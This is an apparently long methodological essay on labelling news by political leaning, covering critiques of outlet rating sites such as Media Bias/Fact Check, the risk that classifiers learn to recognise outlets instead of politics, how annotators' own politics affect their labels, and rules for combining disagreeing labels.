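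Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, scores outlets from −10 to +10. Economic ideology and social values count for 35% each, and balance in news reports and bias in editorials for 15% each. In the site's own example, an outlet scores −2.5 on economics, −7.5 on social values, −5 on news and 0 on editorials, for a total of about −4.3, or Left-Center. If the reviewer moved the economic score one step, from "regulated market economy" to "social democracy", the total would be −5.1, or Left. If an outlet scored +7.5 on economics and −7.5 on social values, those two scores, which make up 70% of the weighting, would cancel out, and the outlet could be rated "Least Biased" despite strong libertarian views.

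In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026), Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues found the ratings site Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) in 372 of the 10,642 papers they collected. They judged that none of the 372 adequately described the ratings as one person's opinions. The site's owner, Dave Van Zandt, makes all final editorial decisions and says on the site that he is not a journalist. Yet Baly and colleagues listed MBFC among platforms where "highly qualified journalists" make the judgements. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues also point out that researchers can't get the original 20-point bias scores through the site's data service. They can get only five categories from left to right and four others, such as "satire" and "questionable", that don't indicate a left-right position.

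MBFC has since reworded parts of its method. It now calls its ratings "structured human assessments", and it cites the count of 372 papers without mentioning the advice to stop using MBFC. Its database also mixes methods, because it has applied the current one only to outlets reviewed since January 2025. The 2024 methodology page scored CNN at 5.50, "moderate left", as an example, while the browser audit, published in 2026, used a CNN score of −3.6, which is Left-Center. The difference of about two points doesn't show that CNN moved towards the centre, since it may come from the change of method.

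The criticisms of MBFC for one editor's control and for missing scores are strong. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues go further and argue that its data merely quantifies hegemony, the ideas that a ruling class presents as common sense, and that researchers mistake familiar conclusions for accurate ones. This broader claim is harder to test, because a familiar rating can also be correct.

### Scoring an outlet by its audience

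Researchers can also ignore what an outlet publishes and look at who shares it. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched over 1.5 million Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored about 129,000 websites from links shared between May 2011 and April 2022. Their formula is

P = (r − d) / (r + d),

where r is the proportion of Republicans in the panel who shared the site at least once and d is the same proportion for Democrats. Only Republicans share a site at +1, and only Democrats share one at −1.

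Using proportions corrects for the size of each group. If 2,000 of 100,000 Republicans and 3,000 of 200,000 Democrats share a site, r is 2%, d is 1.5%, and the score is +0.14, even though more Democrats shared the site. CNN scores −0.132, so a Republican in the panel was about 77% as likely as a Democrat to share it.

This method builds in other judgements, although no panel has to decide what "left" means. A score of zero means that an outlet is equally popular with Democrats and Republicans, and independents aren't counted. For the main version of the score, a data company's model estimates each person's party, with cut-offs at a 35% and 65% probability of voting Democratic. The estimates match party registration for 94% of registered Democrats and Republicans where that data is available.

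An outlet's location also affects its score. News 9, a local outlet in Oklahoma City, scores +0.297, while Wicked Local, which covers towns around Boston, scores −0.387, much further left than CNN. This is probably because Oklahoma votes Republican and Massachusetts votes Democratic, so even a report on a burst water main would get its political label from how the area votes. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) warns of another problem with scores of this kind, which is that people also share articles to denounce them.

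Audience scores are useful for studying which party's supporters see which sites, and they cover many small outlets that no panel has rated. But they are a poor way to label articles by what they argue, and Yang and colleagues say that their score does not evaluate content.

### How far the ratings agree

Researchers usually report agreement as a correlation, and the correlations are high. The Google Search study used share-based scores that correlate at 0.96 with the most widely used alternative. In *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* (2023), scores based on an audience's average leaning correlate highly with ratings from surveys, link-sharing, crowd workers and experts. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) finds that hand-coded ideology scores correlate at 0.92 with MBFC for seven outlets and at 0.95 with Ad Fontes for eight. This last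 result is weaker than it looks, because a handful of outlets from both ends of the spectrum will produce a high correlation fairly easily.

A correlation shows that two raters put outlets in a similar order, but a classifier's labels also depend on where each rater draws the boundaries between categories, which can differ widely. In the same comparison, MBFC scores the left-wing blog Wonkette −8.0 and Fox News +8.0, equally far from the centre. Ad Fontes scores them −25.02 and +11.24, which puts Fox less than half as far from the centre as Wonkette. Fox falls at the start of MBFC's published band for "extreme right" and near the middle of Ad Fontes' band for "skews right". In the AllSides survey of February 2023, it averaged 3.01, on the border between Lean Right and Right.

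Ratings may also agree because they reflect the same reputation of an outlet. Hernandes (2024) gave GPT-4 only the web addresses of news sites and asked it to rate them from far left to far right. Its answers correlated at 0.89 with MBFC's. The model must have relied on what its training data contained about the outlets, perhaps including the ratings themselves. *High level of agreement across different news domain quality ratings* (2022) also finds high correlations among six sets of ratings, but those ratings measure the quality of news sites, and a site can be both reliable and partisan.

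### From the outlet to the article

Labelling articles with their outlet's rating is a form of distant supervision, which means using labels made for another purpose instead of labelling the texts themselves. A developer downloads a list of rated outlets, collects articles from their websites, merges the rating categories into left, centre and right, and gives each article its outlet's category.

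Merging a rater's categories can discard distinctions the rater made. *Analyzing Political Bias and Unfairness in News Articles* (2020) treats as neutral the outlets that Ad Fontes described as skewing left or right. Volf and Simko instead merged the moderate categories in their five-category datasets into left and right. Fox News has an Ad Fontes score of 11.24, so all its articles would be labeled neutral under the first approach and right-wing under the second.

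MBFC's extra categories cause another problem, because "questionable" doesn't indicate a political leaning. *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020) used 1,722 outlets that already had a leaning and 468 more, including Breitbart, that researchers labelled by hand from MBFC's descriptions. Including the 468 was probably right, because leaving them out would have removed many of the most partisan sites, but it made the labels depend on the researchers' judgement as well as MBFC's.

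Copying an outlet's label to all its articles mislabels some of them. A dataset that treats the Washington Post as left, for example, will label all of the conservative columnist Marc Thiessen's columns left. Three studies give very different estimates of how often an article's own label differs from its outlet's. Baly and colleagues found a difference in 1,080 of their 34,737 articles, or 3.11%. Park and colleagues (2023), using expert coders, found a difference in about 5%. Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, had crowd workers rate articles on guns and immigration, and found a difference in more than half.

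The lowest figure, 3.11%, is the least informative, because the article labels were probably not independent judgements. Baly and colleagues took them from AllSides, which has published how it rates outlets and writers but describes no separate process for rating every article. The example page in their paper lists a column on ending the coronavirus lockdown under the right and names Marc Thiessen as its source, and that label matches the rating of Thiessen himself. If AllSides generally starts from the rating of the outlet or writer, 3.11% is closer to the share of articles recorded as exceptions than to an error rate. Volf and Simko nevertheless cite it as evidence that outlet-level labels are accurate enough.

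The crowd workers' figure is probably too high for most projects, because untrained annotators make mistakes, and each mistake can look like an article departing from its outlet. If the two sets of labels were unrelated and the three categories equally common, two-thirds of the articles would differ, so "more than half" is not very far from chance. The figure also depends on the topics, since an outlet may take a firm line on guns but cover immigration mostly through statements from officials. Ganguly and colleagues also tested the assumptions that an outlet's leaning is stable across topics and that annotators' own politics don't affect their labels, and warned researchers against taking either for granted.

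Expert coders avoid some of the crowd's mistakes, but if they can see which outlet published an ambiguous article, they may label it by the outlet's reputation. The true share of ordinary political news articles that don't match their outlet's label is probably well above 3%, given how many centrist articles blind annotators found at Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. A developer should measure this rate on their own data rather than use a figure from a project with different topics.

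### When a model learns the outlet

Even if the copied labels were all correct, a classifier could still learn to recognise the outlet instead of the politics, a shortcut that Baly and colleagues found. In 2020, they tested classifiers on 100 articles from each of 12 of their 73 outlets. They left those outlets' other 5,470 articles out of the training and validation data for the split by outlet, but included them for the random split. They used BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text in sequence, and then tried two remedies on the split by outlet. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Always choosing the most common label would score 41.7.

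| | Random split | Split by outlet | With adversarial loss | With triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 66.2 | 32.3 | 40.6 | 46.4 |
| BERT | 79.8 | 36.8 | 46.2 | 51.4 |

The researchers also trained BERT to identify an article's outlet instead of its political leaning. It picked the right one of 73 outlets 80% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common outlet. They had already tried to remove author and outlet names from the articles, so the model was presumably relying on style, layout or favourite topics.

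The adversarial loss penalises a model for keeping information about the outlet. One part of the network turns the article into a list of numbers. From those numbers, a first classifier predicts the leaning and a second tries to name the outlet. The part that reads the article learns to minimise

loss for leaning − λ × loss for outlet,

where a loss is a measure of how wrong a classifier is. It therefore improves when the first classifier succeeds and the second fails. The setting λ controls how much the second matters, and 0.7 worked best. The method has a built-in difficulty with this dataset. Leaning and outlet almost coincide, so erasing the outlet tends to erase some of the leaning too.

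The triplet loss works on three articles at a time. The first is the anchor. The second has the anchor's leaning but comes from a different outlet, and the third comes from the anchor's outlet but has a different leaning. If D is the distance between two articles' lists of numbers, the loss is

max(D(anchor, second) − D(anchor, third) + ε, 0).

Suppose the two articles with the same leaning are 0.9 apart, the two with different leanings are 0.4 apart, and the margin ε is 0.2. The loss is 0.7, and training moves the first pair together and the second pair apart. Once the distances are 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is zero. Articles with the same leaning end up close together, regardless of which outlet published them.

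This remedy did best, but it needs outlets that have published articles with different labels. Each triplet must include at least one article whose label differs from its outlet's, and the whole dataset has only 1,080 such articles. The researchers built 35,017 triplets, so each of these articles appeared in at least 32 on average. Nobody could build triplets from a dataset labeled entirely by outlet, because every article would share its outlet's label. The gains were also modest. BERT finished about 10 points above always choosing the most common label, on a test of only 12 outlets and with one training run per model. Accuracy rose to 72% when the researchers added the Twitter biographies of each outlet's followers, but this again gives the model information about the outlet.

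An earlier competition, SemEval-2019 Task 4, had already raised doubts about distant supervision. Teams built software to detect hyperpartisan news, meaning articles with an extreme left or right bias. The organisers supplied 754,000 articles with outlet-level labels and 1,273 that people had labelled individually, some of which they kept for testing. Baly and colleagues report that all the top systems got their best results by training only on the individually labelled articles. The other articles didn't help, presumably because systems trained on them learned to recognise hyperpartisan publishers. Teams didn't have to distinguish left from right, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifying political leaning.

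### Cross-dataset tests from 2025

In the several years since these experiments, developers have trained newer models on more varied collections. Volf and Simko tested whether that solved the problem. They trained models on nine datasets at a time and tested them on the one left out, then trained a final model on all ten. The table gives F1 scores for DeBERTa V3 large, a neural network from 2021, on six of the datasets. Guessing would score about 33 with three categories and 50 with two.

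| Test dataset | Categories | Dataset left out of training | Dataset included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baly and colleagues' articles | 3 | 64.3 | 89.0 |
| BIGNEWSBLN (news) | 3 | 52.0 | 88.6 |
| CommonCrawl (news) | 3 | 45.9 | 88.9 |
| Qbias (short news texts) | 3 | 42.3 | 57.9 |
| Party platforms | 2 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| Politicians' tweets | 2 | 71.3 | 82.1 |

Training on a variety of datasets did help. Among smaller models trained on one dataset each, the best type averaged 81 on the three-category datasets it had seen and 46 on the others. Training on nine datasets still left a gap of 43 points on the CommonCrawl articles. Models that classify whether a text is political lost only about five points on unfamiliar datasets, so the problem is much worse for political leaning.

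The gap may have several causes, because the datasets differ in text length, years covered and the meaning of their labels, as well as in their outlets. The gap for new outlets may also be larger than the table shows. All four of the table's news datasets use AllSides' ratings, so they probably share many publishers, and a model may already have been trained on an outlet's articles from another dataset. Volf and Simko acknowledge that they haven't checked whether their final models learned to recognise outlets. The high scores in the last column are therefore a poor guide to how the models would label a newspaper that wasn't in their training data.

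### Checks a developer can run

The first check is to keep some outlets entirely out of training and validation. Twelve outlets are too few for a precise estimate, so the held-out group should rotate until every outlet has been held out, and the score for each should be published. Copies of the same story can spoil the test, because newspapers reprint agency reports. Volf and Simko looked for duplicates by taking 50 characters from the middle of one article and searching for them in others, and found that about half of one dataset's 7,722 articles matched articles in Baly and colleagues' collection. The held-out score should appear beside the score for always choosing the most common label, since a model can score lower than that.

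Removing names is worth doing but isn't enough. A developer should delete mastheads, bylines, web addresses and standard phrases such as invitations to subscribe, and then train a second model to guess the outlet from the remaining text. If it succeeds, a classifier could still learn to label articles by outlet. A large language model can be tested more directly by giving it the same article under several mastheads and counting how often the label changes. Hernandes's result suggests that a web address alone could influence the answer.

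The developer should also test the model on later articles than it was trained on, by training it on articles up to a certain year and having it classify those published afterwards. Each article's label should come from the rating its outlet had at the time of publication, where old ratings are available. Someone who downloaded AllSides' ratings in November 2025 would have labelled The Bulwark's whole archive "right", and someone who did so three months later would have labelled the same articles "left". Testing familiar outlets in new years and new outlets in familiar years also helps, because a single test that changes both can't show which one caused a drop in performance.

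None of these checks shows whether the outlet-level labels were right. To find out, people have to read a random sample of articles with the outlets' names removed and label them by the team's own definition. If 20% of the labels in a sample of 300 articles were wrong, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a dataset with 5% wrong labels from one with 50%.

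## Choosing the people who label

A team has to choose annotators whether it labels every article by hand or only checks a sample. Annotators' politics and knowledge of the parties can affect their labels. If people on the left and right label the same article differently, the ground truth depends on how many of each the team recruited. Experiments suggest that this problem is minor when a text states its position outright and more serious when the text is vague.

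### Do left and right annotators give different labels?

Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, tested this with posts from American political forums on Reddit. They paired posts that mentioned the same political subject, such as a politician or party. One post in each pair came from a user who mostly took part in left-wing forums and the other from a user of right-wing ones. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, then picked the post they thought was more likely to come from someone on the left or, for some pairs, on the right.

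Each worker judged 18 of these pairs, along with 8 easier ones that tested basic political knowledge. Shen and Rosé dropped 22 of the 180 workers for getting fewer than 75% of the easy pairs right. The remaining 158 judged 630 pairs between them. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 on the easy pairs and 0.39 on the rest. If both answers were about equally common, these values would mean that two workers disagreed on roughly 13% of the easy pairs and 31% of the others.

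| Annotators' politics | Number | Alpha | Judgements per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 89 | 0.427 | 2.5 |
| Right | 43 | 0.372 | 1.2 |
| Centre | 26 | 0.325 | 0.7 |
| All | 158 | 0.388 | 4.5 |

The last column is an average and assumes that everyone judged all 18 pairs. People with similar politics agreed with each other only slightly more than the whole group did, and centrists agreed less. Alpha was also lower among people who rarely followed election news (0.336) or didn't use Reddit (0.359), so familiarity with this kind of argument seems to matter.

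Shen and Rosé then compared the majority answers of different groups. Left and right differed on 28% of pairs, more than any other two groups. This disagreement was probably due mainly to the difficulty of the task. Each pair had only about one judgement from the right, so that group's "majority" was often a single person, and any two annotators picked at random would have differed about as often. Reddit users who didn't know the site's political forums also differed from non-users on 26% of pairs, although neither group was defined by its politics.

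The pattern of disagreement is better evidence that politics mattered. Left and right annotators differed most over prominent partisan names, such as the Republican Party (54% of pairs) and Joe Biden (39%). They were also less likely to attribute a post to their own side if it abused the other side. For example, right-leaning annotators were less likely than left-leaning ones to attribute a post calling Biden a "pedophile" to the right. Shen and Rosé suggest that annotators may have wanted to make their own side look good. A team that recruits twice as many people from the left as from the right, as this one did, could therefore label too much abuse as right-wing, and a classifier trained on those labels could then treat insults as a sign of the right.

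Annotators' party affects some labelling questions more than others. For *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Party had a significant effect on what annotators thought a comment was about, but not on whether they thought the commenter was vaccinated or regretted it. Agreement scores alone would not have revealed the effect on subject labels, because kappa for that question was 0.51 between Democrats and Republicans and almost identical between either party and the independents. A team therefore needs to compare how often each group chooses each label, as well as how well the groups agree.

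Studies of related tasks have also found that annotators' politics affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that labels for both American images and Dutch texts differed by annotators' political identity, and that labels also differed by gender. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, used about 82,000 ratings that 5,575 American adults gave to political images to predict how different groups would rate an image. Sirotkina argues that a single label for each image favours whichever group supplied the most annotators.

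### Explicit and vague texts

For the experiment in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read short sentences about a party and an issue, then said whether the party was in favour, against or had no stance. They could also answer "don't know". Some sentences were explicit ("Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult") and others were vague ("Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders"). The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw the party's name or just "X".

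The team scored the answers under two rules. Under the strict rule, the only correct answer for a vague sentence is that it has no stance. For three of the four vague sentences, the lenient rule also accepts a stance that a reader could infer. The plan the team registered before the Dutch study included only the strict rule. The American study, a later replication, had no registered plan of its own.

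With explicit sentences, almost everyone gave the right answer. The distance between people's own politics and the party's had practically no effect on their accuracy in either country, although the researchers had expected people to do worse as it grew. The estimate was 0.002, on the border of statistical significance in the Netherlands. Three other measures of ideology also showed no bias.

Most people read a stance into the vague sentences, usually a negative one. Ideological distance from the party had small, inconsistent effects on how they read these sentences. Under the strict rule, the predicted share of correct answers in the Netherlands rose from about 30% among people closest to the party to 40% among those furthest away. Under the lenient rule, the predicted share in the United States fell with distance by about 5 percentage points. Greater distance also made Dutch participants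 more likely, and Americans less likely, to read a stance into a vague sentence under the lenient rule.

The results for political knowledge were no clearer. Americans who knew less about politics were more likely to match the researchers' answers, but in the Netherlands, people who knew more were. The tests on vague sentences gave different results by country and scoring rule, and overall they didn't support the hypothesis that knowledgeable people read more into such sentences. The article's discussion nevertheless describes a clear effect of knowledge on them.

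The finding on explicit sentences is fairly convincing because the samples were large. It is also encouraging for teams that define left and right by positions on issues, since people who oppose a position can evidently still recognise it. But participants only had to identify a party's stance in one sentence, which is much easier than judging the leaning of a whole article. Van der Velden and colleagues also expect vague sentences to be typical in political news.

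*BiasLab* gives some idea of what happens with real articles. In a pilot with 16 articles and five Mechanical Turk workers for each, Solaiman (2025), in *BiasLab*, found that workers often disagreed when an article implied its bias through tone or omission. Some treated any criticism of Donald Trump as left-leaning. Long passages also tired them, so in the main study they worked mostly from three excerpts of each article. Two workers rated the tone of each of 300 articles towards each party, and Solaiman turned the ratings into labels of left, centre or right. All the articles came from outlets that AllSides and Ad Fontes Media place to the left or right of centre:

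| Workers' label | Articles |
|---|---|
| Same side as the outlet | 144 |
| Centre | 72 |
| Opposite side to the outlet | 54 |
| One worker said left, the other right | 30 |

The first three rows appear to overstate agreement, because Solaiman used the partisan label when one worker chose the centre and the other chose a side. Even so, 126 of those 270 articles (47%) got a different label from their outlet. That is much closer to earlier crowd workers' figure of "more than half" for articles on guns and immigration than to expert coders' 5%.

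The 54 articles on the "wrong" side are harder to interpret. They may have departed from their outlets' usual politics, or the workers may have misread them. If most of the workers leaned the same way, their own views could also explain some of the labels. Nobody can check this because the study didn't record the workers' politics, which would have taken two or three survey questions.

### Hiding the party's name

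A party's name can change how annotators label a political text. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 manifesto statements each about immigration, with party names assigned at random and some statements left without one. Coders were more likely to label a statement pro-immigration if it carried the name of the Greens. The names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. The coders seem to have relied on party names mainly when a statement was ambiguous. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) applies the same test to language models.

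The result for the populist radical right is less clear. According to the article's abstract, coders were less likely to choose the anti-immigration label when they saw that party's name, the opposite of what its reputation would suggest. Van der Velden and colleagues describe the same finding in reverse, saying that coders were more likely to see the party as opposed to immigration. Because the experiment had only ten coders and covered a single issue, it is better evidence that names can influence labels than of how much they do.

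Van der Velden and colleagues tested whether masking, the obvious remedy, would weaken the effects of ideology and knowledge. Masking means replacing the name with something like "X" before annotators see the text. It did not change the effect of ideology in either country. It also did not change the effect of knowledge under the strict rule, and under the lenient rule it weakened that effect only in the Netherlands.

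Masking looked more useful in a further analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance. Vague wording lowered the chance of a correct answer by 45 percentage points when the party's name was visible and by 30 when it was masked. The share of people who read a stance into a vague sentence fell from 85% to 80% with masking. Both differences were statistically significant, but because the analysis was exploratory, a new experiment is needed to confirm them. Even with masking, four out of five people found a stance in sentences that were meant to have none. Training annotators to use the "no stance" option might do more than masking.

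The immigration results add to the doubt. In the analysis by issue, masking made people more likely to read a stance into the sentence. Yet according to the article, the masked version of the vague immigration sentence was also the only one that people did not generally read as taking a stance.

Masking the speaker's name removes information that an annotator may need. A sentence such as "X says the tax system must be changed" could come from almost any party. Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017), in *ConStance*, warn that researchers often overlook how their choice of context affects annotation. Hiding the name makes sense when labels are meant to describe a text's wording, but it should usually stay when they are meant to describe how readers react to the text, since readers will see the name.

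Developers who mask party names in the texts they give annotators should also mask them in the classifier's input. A classifier trained on the original texts can still learn to associate a party's name with a label.

### Mixed teams

For *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether tweets from accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency were political. Some of the accounts targeted liberals, some targeted conservatives and others shared news. The workers believed they were moderating a real website that was banning political content. Some workers answered only "Is this political?", while others applied Twitter's own policy on political content. The paper reports 468 participants, but the exclusions it lists would leave only 281 of the 627 workers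 hired.

A worker's party had no significant effect on the chance of a correct answer, but the type of account that posted the tweet did. Workers answered correctly for 83% to 84% of tweets from accounts targeting conservatives and only 69% to 73% of tweets from accounts targeting liberals. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues treat this gap as a possible source of unfair moderation.

Another explanation concerns the ground truth. Two members of the research team had labelled the tweets using a definition from political communication theory that the workers never saw. The researchers labelled only about 12% of the tweets from liberal-targeting accounts as political, compared with about half of those from conservative-targeting accounts. If the workers saw a similar mix, more than half of their errors on the liberal-targeting tweets must have been tweets that they labelled "political" and the researchers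 labelled "not political". Some of those labels may have been reasonable under a broader definition.

The researchers also grouped the workers into teams of two or three to test the effect of mixing their politics. Under a "one-yes" rule, a team labeled a tweet political if at least one member did. Teams with both Democrats and Republicans had more than twice the odds of a correct answer. Among teams using Twitter's policy, precision was 0.95 for mixed teams, 0.89 for all-Democrat teams and 0.75 for all-Republican teams. But when the question was simply "Is this political?", all-Republican teams had perfect precision and mixed teams had 0.96.

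These results are less certain than the paper's title suggests. A one-yes rule can only add political labels, so a team's recall can't be lower than that of any member on the same tweets. Yet reported recall fell from nearly 0.7 for individuals to 0.41 or less for teams. The team accuracy of 92% to 94% under Twitter's policy is also impossible with a recall of 0.35 if around 38% of the tweets were political, as in the full collection. The analysis may have counted a team as correct whenever any member was. In that case, mixed teams would do better simply because their members gave more varied answers. There are good reasons to recruit a politically mixed group, but this experiment is weak evidence that it makes labels more accurate.

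### Students, crowd workers, experts and balanced panels

Whom to recruit depends first on what the labels are for. Van der Velden and colleagues distinguish research on the author of a text from research on its audience. A researcher comparing the positions of two newspapers needs annotators trained to apply one definition consistently. If the study is about how voters understand those newspapers, the annotators should resemble the voters, and training them heavily would spoil the results.

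Students are convenient for a university project and tend to know a good deal about politics. That knowledge can be a disadvantage, because they may read a position into a text that only hints at it. They are also unlikely to be politically typical. For their Bangla dataset, Lia and colleagues recruited graduate students from three academic fields who followed national news and had no ties to media outlets. Excluding people with media ties was a sensible precaution against professional loyalties, but students from different fields can still share the same politics.

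Crowd workers are cheap and easy to find in large numbers. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues paid $1.21 for ten judgements, about 12 cents each. At that rate, three labels for each of 10,000 tweets would cost about $3,600 before the platform's fees, and full articles would cost considerably more. They report the pay as $7.25 an hour, but $1.21 for the stated 15 minutes is only $4.84 an hour, and low pay gives workers a reason to rush.

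Crowd workers also tend to be younger and more liberal than the general public, which can change the labels. Suppose that 40% of left-leaning annotators and 70% of right-leaning ones would call a particular article left. In a pool with 89 people on the left and 43 on the right, as in the Reddit study, just under half would call it left. With equal numbers from each side, 55% would. A majority vote would therefore label the article left only in the balanced pool.

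Experts usually agree more, but studies rarely have many of them. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three annotators marking biased words reached an alpha of 0.47, while the two most experienced reached 0.61. Three researchers labelled news about the Israel–Gaza war for *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025). They reached a kappa of 0.65 to 0.68 and met weekly to settle disagreements. The two researchers who labelled tweets for Thebault-Spieker and colleagues agreed 76% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second, after discussing their differences.

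Such agreement shows that experts can learn to apply a definition in the same way, but it doesn't show that people with other politics would accept the result. Often, only one expert reads each text for most of a collection. The two tweet coders, for example, split the last 80% of their collection between them. *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos* reports that nearly every manifesto in the data behind the RILE index had been labelled only once, by a single coder.

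A balanced panel has fixed numbers of people from the left, centre and right. It prevents one side from outvoting the other merely because more of its members signed up, and it lets a team measure whether the groups differ. The main difficulty is finding the people. If a team wants three annotators from each group for each of 300 articles, and each person reads 18, it needs 150 people, 50 from each group. If only 16% of volunteers are centrists, as in the Reddit study, the team would have to survey about 300 people to find 50 centrists. Centrists also had the lowest agreement in that study, so a balanced panel may produce less consistent labels than a group of politically engaged volunteers.

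For a classifier of news articles, the best compromise is probably to have a balanced panel of left and right annotators label a sample first, say 300 articles out of 30,000. If the two sides label the explicit articles alike, the team can use a smaller trained group for those and spend the rest of its budget on the vague ones. If they don't, the team finds out before labeling the full set.

### A recruiting procedure

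1. Ask about politics before assigning any articles, preferably in a separate survey a few days earlier. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues displayed each worker's political orientation on the screen during the task, which could have encouraged people to answer as partisans. The Reddit survey is a good model for American annotators. It asked people to place themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, with an "I don't know" option, and to say how strongly they identified with each of seven parties.

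2. Keep people whose answers don't fit one side. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues excluded liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats, and counted 113 of the 627 workers they hired as inconsistent in their politics. Excluding such people makes the groups tidier but removes some of those most likely to see an article differently from either party.

3. Measure political knowledge with a few factual questions, and ask how often people follow the news. Van der Velden and colleagues used three standard questions from an American election survey and six from a Dutch one. Annotators should also know the source of the texts, since someone who follows newspapers closely may still miss the slang of a political forum.

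4. Screen annotators on easy examples, with equal numbers from the left and right. The Reddit study required at least six correct answers out of eight, which someone guessing at random would achieve about one time in seven. With 16 questions and the same 75% pass mark, the chance falls to about one in 26. Record how many people from each political group fail, because a screening test can itself exclude one side. If the test explains the correct answers, as *BiasLab*'s did, it also teaches annotators its writer's idea of bias.

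5. Remove outlet names and bylines from every article. Where the wording is vague, show a random half of each political group a version with party names masked. If the two versions get different labels, annotators are relying on the names, and the team has to decide whether its definition allows that.

6. Give each article in the first sample to several people from every group. One right-leaning annotator per article is too few to separate that person's habits from the group's.

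7. Report the number of annotators in each group, the alpha within each group and between groups, and how often each group chose each label. Do this separately for explicit and vague texts, since a high overall alpha may come mostly from the easy ones. Publish the individual labels with anonymous annotator numbers and broad political categories. Leave out details such as age and home town, which could identify someone whose political views are now in the file.

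## Turning disagreement into a label

Most classifiers learn from one label per text, so when annotators disagree, the team has to combine their answers into one label. The same answers can produce different labels depending on the rule the team chooses. The reason for the disagreement also matters, because a team should correct mistakes but not reasonable differences in interpretation.

### Error, bias and valid disagreement

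Van der Velden and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, depending on whether the annotators agree and whether the text has a single correct reading:

| | Annotators agree | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One correct reading | Valid agreement | Error or bias |
| More than one reasonable reading | Agreement from a one-sided pool | Valid disagreement |

Disagreement about a label is easiest to miss when the annotators all have similar politics. Five students who all vote for the same party might agree that a column is centrist when half the country would place it on the left.

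A team has to decide whether a text has one correct reading before it can determine the outcome from its data. In van der Velden and colleagues' experiment, an American who saw a stance in "the tax system should be implemented differently" was wrong under the strict scoring rule but right under the lenient one.

The team can still check for slips by giving annotators some of the same articles a few weeks later, without showing them their first answers. Someone who often contradicts their earlier labels was probably guessing. The team can also ask annotators on both sides of a disagreement which passage and which part of the definition they relied on. If one side overlooked a sentence, its label is an error. If both can defend their answers under the written definition, the disagreement is valid, as it might be for an opinion piece supporting legal cannabis and low taxes.

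Annotator bias appears as a pattern across many articles. If left- and right-leaning annotators disagree on texts that state their position outright, their politics are probably biasing their labels. On vague texts, the same disagreement may come from two fair readings. One test is to rewrite a vague sentence so that it takes an explicit position and show it to new annotators. If the disagreement disappears, the vague wording probably caused it.

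If a pool of annotators is one-sided, only people from outside it can show that. Suppose 30% of a group missing from the pool would reject the label the pool agreed on. Five people picked at random from that group would include at least one who rejects it 83% of the time, so even a small extra sample is worth paying for.

### Counting the same answers in different ways

Suppose a pool of annotators has the same political mix as in the Reddit study, with 89 on the left, 43 on the right and 26 in the centre. They are asked whether a post is right-leaning, and 70% of the left, 25% of the right and 40% of the centre say yes. These answers are invented, but the pattern is plausible for an abusive post that neither side wants to claim as its own.

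The pooled vote is (89 × 70% + 43 × 25% + 26 × 40%) ÷ 158, or 52.8%, so the post is right-leaning by majority vote. If each group counts equally, the result is (70% + 25% + 40%) ÷ 3, or 45%, and it isn't. Weighting to a population can give either answer, depending on the population:

| Rule | Share saying "right-leaning" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the pool | 52.8% | Right-leaning |
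| Equal weight per group | 45.0% | Not right-leaning |
| Weighted to a country that is 30% left, 35% centre, 35% right | 43.8% | Not right-leaning |
| Weighted to a city that is 55% left, 25% centre, 20% right | 53.5% | Right-leaning |

Majority vote favours the largest group in the pool, and it is also unstable when few people label each text. Three annotators drawn at random from this pool would call the post right-leaning about 54% of the time, so two identical posts sent to different trios would get different labels about half the time. When the labels differ, a classifier trained on both posts would learn from contradictory examples.

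Population weights favour the largest groups in the chosen population. They suit a study of how the public reads the news, provided that the recruits are typical of their groups. Equal weights favour small groups, so here each centrist's answer counts 3.4 times as much as a left-wing recruit's. For a classifier that affects both sides, equal weight for left and right seems the better default, because the label then doesn't depend on how many people from each side volunteered. How much weight the centre should get is harder to say.

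When annotators rate articles on a scale, averaging gives extreme ratings more influence. If three people rate an article −1 (slightly left) and two rate it +2 (far right), most of them think it leans left, but the average is +0.2, slightly right of centre. Opposite ratings can also cancel out to a "centre" label that nobody chose.

Teams also ask an expert to settle disputes. This is a good way to catch misread instructions, but on a contested text it gives the expert's view priority over everyone else's. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites an earlier study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech, and either group could claim to be the experts.

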